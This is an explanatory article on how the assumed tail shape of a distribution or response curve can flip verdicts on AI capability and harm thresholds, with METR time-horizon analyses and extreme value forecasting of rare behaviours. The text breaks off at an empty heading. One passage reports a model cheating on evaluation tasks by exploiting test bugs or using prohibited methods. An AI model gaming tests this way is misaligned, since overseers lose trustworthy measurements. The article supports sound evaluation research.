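# How assumed distribution tails affect conclusions that an AI capability or effect has crossed a threshold

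## How a threshold verdict depends on the shape of a distribution

Developers, regulators and independent evaluators often want to know whether an AI system has crossed a level they set in advance. The level may be the length of task the system can complete, its rate of harmful output, or the factor by which it raises human productivity. A threshold verdict is the conclusion that the measured quantity lies above or below that level. Evaluators reach it from limited data, such as a few hundred tasks, a few thousand queries, or sometimes a few dozen people. They usually assume a distribution or curve, fit it to the data, and base the verdict on the fit.

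The assumed shape of the distribution can determine the verdict when the threshold lies far beyond the observations, but it matters little when the threshold lies among them. Most observations fall near typical values and very few are extreme, so two shapes may fit the data about equally well yet imply probabilities at a distant threshold that differ by a factor of four, or of several hundred.

### Quantiles, exceedance probabilities and tails

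The exceedance probability of a level x is the probability that a quantity X is larger than x. As a function of x, it is called the survival function, S(x) = P(X > x), because in studies of lifetimes it gives the share of patients or machines still going after time x. A quantile is the level that has a given exceedance probability. For example, half of all values exceed the median, and 5% exceed the 95th percentile. A threshold verdict can be stated in terms of either a probability or a quantile, so "fewer than 1 in 500 responses score above 20" means the same as "the 99.8th percentile of the scores is below 20".

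The bulk of a distribution is the range where most observations lie, and the tail consists of the extreme values beyond it. There is no natural boundary between them. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) marks the start of the tail with a minimum value and fits a curve only to the observations above it. A distribution is thin-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off quickly, as in the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls off slowly, as in the Pareto distribution, also called a power law.

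Five families of distributions cover most of the relevant cases. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the other letters are parameters that the analyst estimates.

| Distribution | Survival function S(x) | Behaviour far out in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ) | Falls faster than an exponential |
| Weibull | exp(−(x/λ)^k) | Exponential at k = 1, slower for k below 1, faster for k above 1 |
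| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | Slower than any Weibull, faster than any Pareto |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (x/m)^β) | Approaches a Pareto with exponent β |
| Pareto | (x/x_min)^(−a), for x above x_min | Each doubling of x divides S by 2^a |

The logarithm of a lognormal variable follows a normal distribution, and the logarithm of a log-logistic variable follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Engineers use the Weibull distribution extensively to model failure times, according to *Weibull Distribution*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

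The lognormal and the Pareto are easy to confuse. On log-log axes, the survival function of a Pareto is a straight line, while that of a lognormal curves downward, sometimes very gently. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) describes the lognormal as superficially like a Pareto whose exponent slowly increases with x. If the lognormal's spread is wide enough, the exponent can look constant over several powers of ten. But it grows without limit, so the lognormal density eventually drops below that of every Pareto.

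### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives each of a system's responses a severity score. The median score is 1 and the 95th percentile is 5. The evaluator will tolerate scores above a threshold of 20 in at most 1 response in 500, an exceedance probability of 0.002. All figures in this example are illustrative. The Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic distributions each have two parameters, so the median and 95th percentile determine each curve.

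For the lognormal, a median of 1 makes μ = ln 1 = 0. The 95th percentile of a normal variable lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so σ = (ln 5)/1.645 = 0.978. The threshold then lies (ln 20)/0.978 = 3.06 standard deviations above the mean of the log scores, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.0011.

For the log-logistic, m equals the median, which is 1. The probability of exceeding a score of 5 is 0.05, so 1 + 5^β = 20 and β = ln 19/ln 5 = 1.83. At the threshold of 20, (20/m)^β = 20^1.83, or about 240, so the exceedance probability is 1/241, or 0.0041.

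A Weibull distribution with a median of 1 has the survival function S(x) = 2^(−x^k). Setting the 95th percentile at 5 gives 5^k = log₂ 20 = 4.32, so k = 0.909. At the threshold of 20, x^k is 20^0.909 = 15.2, so the probability of exceeding the threshold is 2^(−15.2), or about 0.00003.

| Shape | 90th percentile | 99.8th percentile | Probability of a score above 20 | Verdict at 1 in 500 | Probability of a score above 100 |
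|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 3.7 | 11.2 | 0.00003 (1 in 39,000) | Within tolerance | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lognormal | 3.5 | 16.7 | 0.0011 (1 in 910) | Within tolerance | 0.0000013 (1 in 790,000) |
| Log-logistic | 3.3 | 29.8 | 0.0041 (1 in 240) | Over tolerance | 0.00022 (1 in 4,600) |

The system passes under two of the shapes and fails under the third, although all three have the same median and 95th percentile. The curves cross at the 95th percentile, so the lowest curve below that point is the highest above it. An analyst who looked only as far as the 90th percentile would think the log-logistic had the lightest tail of the three.

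The normal and Pareto distributions are poor candidates for these scores. A normal distribution through the same two quantiles would put about a third of the scores below zero. A Pareto would allow no score below 0.62, though its upper tail is not absurd. It would put 0.69% of the scores above 20, more than the log-logistic does.

A few hundred scores might well rule out the Weibull, one of the three remaining distributions. It differs from the other two mainly among the lowest scores, where the share below a given level differs from the lognormal's by up to ten percentage points. Ruling it out would not settle the verdict, because the lognormal and the log-logistic lie on opposite sides of the tolerance, and they are the hardest pair to tell apart. The shares of scores they place below any given level always differ by less than two percentage points, while in a sample of 200, chance alone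 moves the share below the true median by about 3.5 points (one standard error). The highest scores would not help much either, because under the log-logistic, 44% of samples of 200 contain no score above 20.

In a related test, Clauset and colleagues drew synthetic samples from a lognormal, an exponential and a true power law, and checked whether a goodness-of-fit test would reject the power law for each. With 100 observations or fewer, the test on average rejected it for none of the three. They acknowledge that the choice between two equally good fits sometimes makes no difference, but distributions that are indistinguishable within the data can lead to enormously different conclusions when an analyst extrapolates far into the tail, for instance to estimate the frequency of major earthquakes or meteor impacts.

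In the worked example, the choice of curve matters more as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 3, well inside the data, the three curves give exceedance probabilities of 12%, 13% and 15%, so few verdicts would depend on which curve is used. At 20, the log-logistic probability is nearly 4 times the lognormal one. At 100, it is about 170 times as large, and the Weibull probability is effectively zero. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 divides the log-logistic probability by 19 and the lognormal probability by more than 870.

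At a threshold of 100, all three curves would meet the old limit of 1 in 500. But someone who worries about scores of 100 presumably regards them as much worse than scores of 20, and would set a stricter limit. If that limit is 1 in 100,000, the lognormal again passes and the log-logistic again fails, exceeding the limit by a factor of more than 20. Over a million responses, the lognormal implies about one score above 100 and the log-logistic about 220.

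Modest errors in a quantile can therefore mean very large errors in an exceedance probability. The 99.8th percentiles of the lognormal and the log-logistic differ by a factor of 1.8, which might be mistaken for ordinary measurement noise. The two distributions give estimates of the same order of magnitude for how bad the worst response in 500 will be, but estimates of different orders of magnitude for how often a response will exceed 100.

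### Where evaluators assume a shape

In the example, the assumed shape described how scores vary from one response to another. Evaluators make similar assumptions about how outcomes vary across tasks or people, for instance when they estimate uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than without it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how queries vary in their elicitation probability, the probability that a model sampled on a given query produces a particular behaviour. Most queries for dangerous chemical instructions have a very low elicitation probability, and a few have a much higher one.

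The researchers forecast what they call behaviour frequency, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. This is an exceedance probability in the sense above. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries in which the behaviour had not yet appeared at that level. One method fitted a lognormal to all the observations (strictly, to the negative logarithms of the elicitation probabilities), and its forecasts were off by between three and four orders of magnitude on average. Another method fitted a straight line, on a suitable scale, to only the ten largest observations, and its forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues attribute the lognormal's failure to the mechanism in the worked example, in which moderate underestimates of the extreme quantiles lead to extreme underestimates of the frequency.

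A threshold verdict can also depend on the shape of the response curve, the assumed function that links task difficulty, dose or load to the probability of success or failure. The tails of this curve represent extreme conditions, such as very short or very long tasks, rather than unusual outcomes. METR is a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) models the probability of success as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, and tries Weibull and Cauchy curves in place of the logistic.

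The logistic version has the same formula as the log-logistic survival function, with task length in place of the score, so the arithmetic above also applies here. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with 50% probability; the 99% horizon is defined the same way. If a hypothetical system completes half of all one-hour tasks and 5% of five-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is one hour under every curve. Its 99% horizon is about 6 minutes under the lognormal, 5 minutes under the log-logistic and 34 seconds under the Weibull. The choice of curve could therefore determine whether the system is judged reliable at five-minute tasks, even though nobody disputes the 50% figure.

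The uncertainty in an estimate has its own distribution, and an evaluator who says that a true value is "very unlikely" to exceed a threshold relies on the tail of that distribution. It may be a sampling distribution, which describes how the estimate would vary over repeated samples, or a Bayesian posterior, which combines the data with a prior. Suppose an average lies three standard errors below the threshold. Under a normal sampling distribution, the probability of an error at least that large in that direction is 0.13%. If the average and its standard error both come from only four measurements, Student's t-distribution is the right one even when the measurements are normally distributed, and the probability is 2.9%, about twenty times as high.

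A threshold verdict can depend even more on the shape of a distribution when that distribution is a prior, because sparse data barely change it. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post that stress-tests METR's modelling, one participant considered placing a lognormal on task lengths in METR's public data, but warned that with a single data point per task the results would be "very prior-driven". They thought this was already true of time horizons at 80% success. An evaluator with so little data can still report an interval, but its width and upper end come largely from the prior.

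A single evaluation may assume a shape for how tasks vary, a response curve over task length, and a sampling distribution for the fitted parameters. Checking one of these assumptions does little to check the others.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Evaluators usually attach a confidence interval to their estimate. An ordinary interval reflects only how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator drew new samples and fitted the same shape to each, though readers may take it to cover all the uncertainty. Resampling methods such as the bootstrap have the same limitation, because the analyst refits the same family of curves to each resampled dataset.

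The severity scores show how large the omission can be. Suppose a maximum-likelihood fit to 1,000 scores gives the lognormal curve above. The usual large-sample formula then gives a 95% interval of 0.0007 to 0.0018 for the exceedance probability at 20, entirely below the tolerance of 0.002. If a fit to the same number of scores gives the log-logistic curve instead, the interval is 0.0031 to 0.0056, entirely above the tolerance. A larger sample would narrow both intervals but would not reduce the distance between the two curves.

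A direct test can often distinguish these two shapes with a thousand scores, so a careful evaluator could catch the mistake, but the test has little power with 100 or 200. The interval doesn't show whether anyone ran the test, and this omission is most serious in small evaluations. It is also easiest to overlook there, because the interval is already wide and looks cautious.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives certificates, which are statistical limits on how likely an AI agent is to complete a multi-step task within a fixed number of tries (its budget). Its impact statement warns that the certificates hold only under modelling assumptions that audits do not test, and that a certified budget "can change substantially when those assumptions change". Such warnings may be uncommon. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that machine-learning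 researchers routinely report confidence intervals or p-values but seldom confront "brittle modelling assumptions", and so make overconfident claims based on a single dataset or a narrow range of conditions.

### Four views on the missing uncertainty

Researchers who work with AI evaluations have responded in four ways.

METR comes closest to the view that one fitted curve is enough for a headline figure if the reasonable alternatives mostly fall within its error bars.

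Jones and colleagues hold that evaluators can use extreme value theory to forecast a tail from the largest observations. This branch of statistics describes the largest values in a sample and the distribution of values above a high level.

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) doubts that evaluations of ordinary size can establish the tail index ξ, which is negative for a bounded tail, zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy tail. Zhou would accept a claim about ξ only after a series of checks fixed in advance.

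In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) assumes no tail shape. Kaur uses the number of approximately independent trials to calculate which harm rates a clean result can provide evidence about and which are too low for any test of feasible size to assess.

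## The view that one fitted curve is enough if alternatives fall within its error bars

The best case for this view is in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, which reports refitting the time-horizon results in eleven other ways and finding that the answers generally stayed within the error bars. The note also contains much of the evidence against basing a verdict on the headline figure alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed that figure, the 50% time horizon, as a way to express AI capability in human working time.

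### How METR fits the curve

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. They take a skilled human anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. An AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It models the probability of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each system separately, METR finds the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood

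Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over tasks, and S is the share of successful attempts at a task. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times.

Solving the first equation for t gives the horizon at any success probability p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β was about 0.59. Together, h and β fix the whole curve. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors warned that the 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. If a system gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon, its 80% horizon can fall.

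METR calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, and it often spans a factor of two in both directions. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Because every refit uses a logistic curve, METR had to test other curves separately.

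There is some evidence that the intervals are reliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, though the growth trend looked a little different.

### A mistake in the slope, and failures on easy tasks

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code fitted each curve by maximising 10 times the log-likelihood minus β². The β² term is a regularisation penalty, meant to keep parameters away from extreme values, and it made every curve slightly too flat. Most of a strong system's results are successes on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong systems. It lowered those of weak systems, and it generally lowered 80% horizons.

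METR fixed the mistake by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. That change is small compared with a factor of two, so the published conclusions still held by METR's standard.

The curve is also sensitive to failures on very short tasks. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on them, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and maximum likelihood penalises confident errors heavily. Suppose a system fails one of ten attempts at one-minute tasks. If the curve predicted 99.9% success, those ten results lower the log-likelihood by 6.9, as much as ten attempts with a predicted success rate of 50%. If the curve predicted 98%, the reduction is only 4.1. With two parameters to adjust, fitting lowers the prediction from 99.9% to 98% mainly by flattening the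 slope, and for a strong system a flatter slope means a longer 50% horizon.

METR showed the size of the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this made the results strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. With an illustrative threshold of 10 hours for the 50% horizon, an improvement on trivial tasks would change the conclusion from "crossed" to "not crossed".

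Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial fall. It was the system closest to the end of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the right-hand end of the curve. Results on tasks that take a human a few minutes therefore affected the conclusion about whether the system could do a day's work. Extreme value theory avoids this by fitting the extreme observations separately.

### Eleven other fits

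Several of METR's alternatives make failures on easy tasks less surprising. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a failure rate of 1 in 200. The author based this on human reliability research, which suggests failure rates of 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 on trivial tasks, but did not choose the exact value carefully. A beta-binomial version keeps that ceiling and also assumes that all attempts at one task share a success probability, which can differ somewhat from the curve's prediction. Eight failures at the same task then count as less evidence than eight independent failures. The Cauchy curve has very thick tails, so its predicted success rates approach 0% and 100% slowly.

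That second assumption is realistic. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Another alternative gives every system the same slope, so the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is identical for all of them. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which treats failure as a "death" that becomes more likely the longer the task. It fitted logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which reduces the influence of predictions near 0 or 1. Four other methods assume no formula: a local regression, a spline that can only fall, a stepwise monotone fit and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

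For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates for Opus 4.6 changed most, with its 50% horizon varying by a factor of about 1.5 across the methods and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

METR tested which curve predicts best by leaving out one task family at a time, refitting the curve for each system, and predicting the system's results on the missing family. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be very similar, which would have made single tasks too easy to predict. The logistic with a common slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood, though the local regression, the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did similarly well. The common slope's success suggests that the suite has too few tasks to estimate a slope for each system, and that pulling slopes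 toward their average would have worked better than the original penalty, which pulled them toward zero.

This kind of cross-validation can rule out a curve that fits badly within the suite. It can't distinguish between curves that differ beyond 30 hours, because no held-out tasks are that long, and it is nearly as weak at distinguishing between curves that predict different failure rates well below 1%.

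### Noise and the choice of tasks

METR's task lengths are uncertain too. METR usually sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it, and a researcher estimates the length if METR has no successful completions. METR found that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of systems whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

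A more ambitious correction, called SIMEX, adds further noise to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6 it reduced the standard estimate by 36%. But the correction assumes that the horizon grows exponentially with the amount of added noise, so it also depends on extrapolating an assumed curve. When METR added as much noise as it believed the data already contained, the change in the estimated horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase. The author could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

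Dropping the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most systems moved by 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from the five AI research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, which are all public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the author thought the scores were legitimate.

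The table shows how these choices combine for Opus 4.6. METR lists the noise-corrected figures with their percentage changes from the uncorrected ones. Most of the uncorrected figures in the table are calculated from those percentages, so they are approximate.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 50%, corrected, private tasks only | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 10 min |
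| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 17 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min | 1 h 8 min |
| Logistic with common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 36 min |

At a threshold of 10 hours, using the common slope alone reverses the conclusion, and correcting for noise reverses it under every curve. At a threshold of 4 hours, no estimate in the 50% columns would reverse it. After METR's noise correction, the estimates from the four curves differ by only about 15%, while restricting the tasks lowers each estimate by a further 24–30%.

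These figures support the author's conclusion that the largest uncertainties are the choice of tasks and the use of human time as a proxy for difficulty. They also partly support METR's view, since all of them are above the lower limit of 5 hours. An evaluator who compares the whole interval with a 10-hour threshold will correctly decline to give a verdict. Problems arise when someone compares the headline 12 hours with the threshold and treats the interval as a minor detail.

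The interval is a weaker defence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the alternatives and corrections mostly lower the 50% horizon, so the headline figure is near the top of the range of reasonable estimates, which the interval does not show. Second, the interval is wide partly because the suite is small. For illustration, suppose the interval extends a factor of two in each direction and narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, as sampling error usually does. A 35% reduction would then fall outside it once the suite had only about 2.6 times as many tasks, or 600. The curves might also converge as tasks were added, but only if the new tasks had lengths at which the curves now disagree.

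Data from inside AI companies suggest that the choice of tasks can matter a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those taking four to eight. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours (illustrative), less than a fifth of METR's figure for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier.

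Naam draws a stronger conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, he puts 80% horizons at about 9 minutes on real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that METR-style figures are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. But he extrapolates the METR-style figures from a general capability index, so they are not METR measurements. Part of the gap may also be a difference in units, because by one estimate he cites, an expert in a field can sometimes finish a task ten times as fast as the skilled but less specialised people whom METR times.

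### A stricter standard of reliability

A horizon at 50% success is of little use to someone who needs a dependable system. According to the January note for METR, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The table below shows five curves extended to higher success rates. Each passes exactly through Opus 4.6's horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. All the figures are illustrative.

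| Curve through the same two points | 90% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 21 min | 7.6 min | 69 s |
| Logistic | 18 min | 5.1 min | 19 s |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 17 min | 4.6 min | 7 s |
| Weibull | 15 min | 3.4 min | 7 s |
| Cauchy | 4 min | 1 s | effectively none |

The logistic curve gives 12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.595), or 19 seconds. The Cauchy curve gives less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, which is shorter than any task in the suite.

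The Cauchy result deserves little weight. The Cauchy implies 92% success on one-minute tasks, compared with 98% for the logistic, and results on short tasks could reveal such a difference. METR also does not list it among the curves that predicted held-out families about as well as the logistic. The Weibull and the logistic with a ceiling are on that list, and they cut the 99% horizon to about a third of the logistic's estimate. Given the human failure rates that inspired the ceiling, it could equally have been set at 0.99, and then there would be no 99% horizon. Toxicologists face the same difficulty when they extend a dose-response curve to very low doses.

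METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to its January note, estimating them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If flawed tasks capped every system's success rate at 98%, every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. On its tracking page, METR says it expects the true horizon at higher reliability to show a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. That expectation concerns the horizon's growth rate and doesn't establish its level, which is needed to judge whether a system has crossed a threshold.

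### Crossing dates

Forecasts of when a horizon will reach some future level need an assumed trend as well as a response curve. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which assumes exponential growth. It justifies this by noting that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. It rejects an S-shaped trend because the data show no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

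*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, fits four trends to the results from METR's current suite. It uses item response theory, the method examiners use to score students and questions on a common scale. Each task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random deviation because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The four trends for the ability of AI systems are a line (exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic (faster than exponential), a power law (slower or faster than exponential), and a saturating curve.

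The four trends fit about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores for predictive accuracy differ by at most about 6 points, and their calibration is nearly identical. But their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the posterior mean dates when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. The post links the longer horizon to a forecast of when AI could automate coding.

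| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either level.

One curve is not enough here by METR's own standard, because the quadratic and power-law means fall outside the linear trend's interval at both levels. With the end of 2030 as an illustrative deadline, the linear trend gives a probability below 2.5% that the horizon will reach 125 years in time, while the quadratic's mean date for reaching it is a year before the deadline. The reanalysis also includes a trend that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the posterior for that date hardly differed from the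 prior.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear trend and a slightly faster power law would fit the full range well. When the author added the older systems, the four trends still scored within about 3 points of one another. The older data also added a visible kink that no single smooth trend fits well, so the author thought the newer data alone were probably better for forecasting.

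Much of the remaining discussion concerned 80% horizons. The post had claimed that METR's were roughly ten times too long because METR measured success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The average success rate is lower on randomly chosen tasks of that length, since hard tasks reduce the average more than easy ones raise it. The METR researcher answered that the logistic fit pools all tasks near a given length, so METR's figure is closer to the horizon for a randomly chosen task. The post's author conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method, but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

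For the newest system in the post's comparison, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on a task of average difficulty, 42 minutes by METR's method and 5 minutes on a random task. A statistician who does some work with METR built a separate Bayesian model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent systems. The statistician suspected that difficulty looked too variable in the post because it mixed timed tasks with tasks whose length was only estimated. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times. Two reasonable models of the 80% horizon on a random task thus disagreed by more than a factor of ten, far more than the factor of two that METR found by changing the response curve.

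The estimated growth rate is much more stable than the time horizons themselves. The reanalysis puts the doubling time under the linear trend at 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times into the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a possible bias that has not been tested.

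A stable doubling time is weak evidence that the rate will last. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Such judgements about future growth can greatly change a forecast. According to the January note for METR, changing a single parameter for how growth accelerates in one well-known forecasting model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

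### Where METR's measurements stand

The suite can no longer reliably measure the most capable systems. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The system exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the task prohibited, and METR (2026) reported that the measured time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats those attempts. Choosing a different response curve does not address that problem, and a bootstrap that resamples scored attempts does not account for uncertainty in the scoring.

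In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks and asked whether the system would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

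Adding longer tasks should help pin down the long end of the curve, where the suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge Opus 4.6. It adds no data at the short end, which determines a 99% horizon. Whether a model passes or fails an open-ended task also depends more on a reviewer's judgement.

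## The view that a tail can be forecast from the largest observations

Fitting only the largest observations keeps results in the bulk of the distribution, such as failures on one-minute tasks, from changing the estimate of the tail. Jones and colleagues take this approach because evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Simulating deployment narrows this gap but does not close it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is on realistic prompts, cannot precisely estimate the rate of sufficiently rare behaviours.

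### Two limit theorems

Suppose an analyst draws n independent values from one distribution and keeps the largest. This maximum tends to grow with n, so the analyst shifts and rescales it to offset the growth. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution other than a single point, that distribution belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. The Weibull distribution here is a mirror image of the one engineers use for failure times, and it has a finite upper bound.

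A companion result describes the excesses over a high level u. Under the same condition, and for a high enough u, the values above u exceed it by amounts that approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually falls like a Pareto tail with exponent 1/ξ (the Fréchet case). If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail (the Gumbel case). If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ| (the Weibull case). *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the distribution to an agent's losses, notes that the average loss in the tail is finite if ξ is below 1.

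Multiplying the formula by the share of observations above u gives the overall probability of exceeding a given level. In the earlier example of severity scores, 5% of scores were above 5, and the evaluator would tolerate at most 1 in 500 (0.002) above 20. Suppose σ is 4 (all figures are illustrative). With ξ = 0, the probability of a score above 20 is 0.0012, which is within the limit. With ξ = 0.3, it is 0.0041, which exceeds the limit. With ξ = −0.2, it is 0.00005, and no score can exceed 25.

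Most textbook distributions satisfy the condition, but an analyst can't learn from the theorems how high u must be. A low level leaves more excesses to fit, but they may not yet follow the generalized Pareto distribution. The limit can also be a poor approximation at realistic sample sizes. The Weibull and lognormal curves in the severity example both have ξ = 0, yet their probabilities of a score above 20 differ by a factor of more than 40. Estimating ξ is also hard, which is why Zhou doubts that ordinary evaluations can establish it.

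### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method, because it assumes the Gumbel case. It has four steps.

1. For each query in the evaluation set, measure the elicitation probability p.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. Scores can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
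3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what fraction of queries would exceed each. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The formula for Q(n) follows from setting S to 1/n. This gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

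Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper by Jones and colleagues misprints log n + b as log n − b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

The line is straight because the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution falls exponentially. Jones and colleagues expect this case, rather than one of the other two, by analogy with training. When developers train a language model, the logarithm of its loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the one with the highest elicitation probability is also a kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of −log p might fall linearly with log n. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but only a test can show whether it holds for a given model and behaviour.

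### A worked forecast

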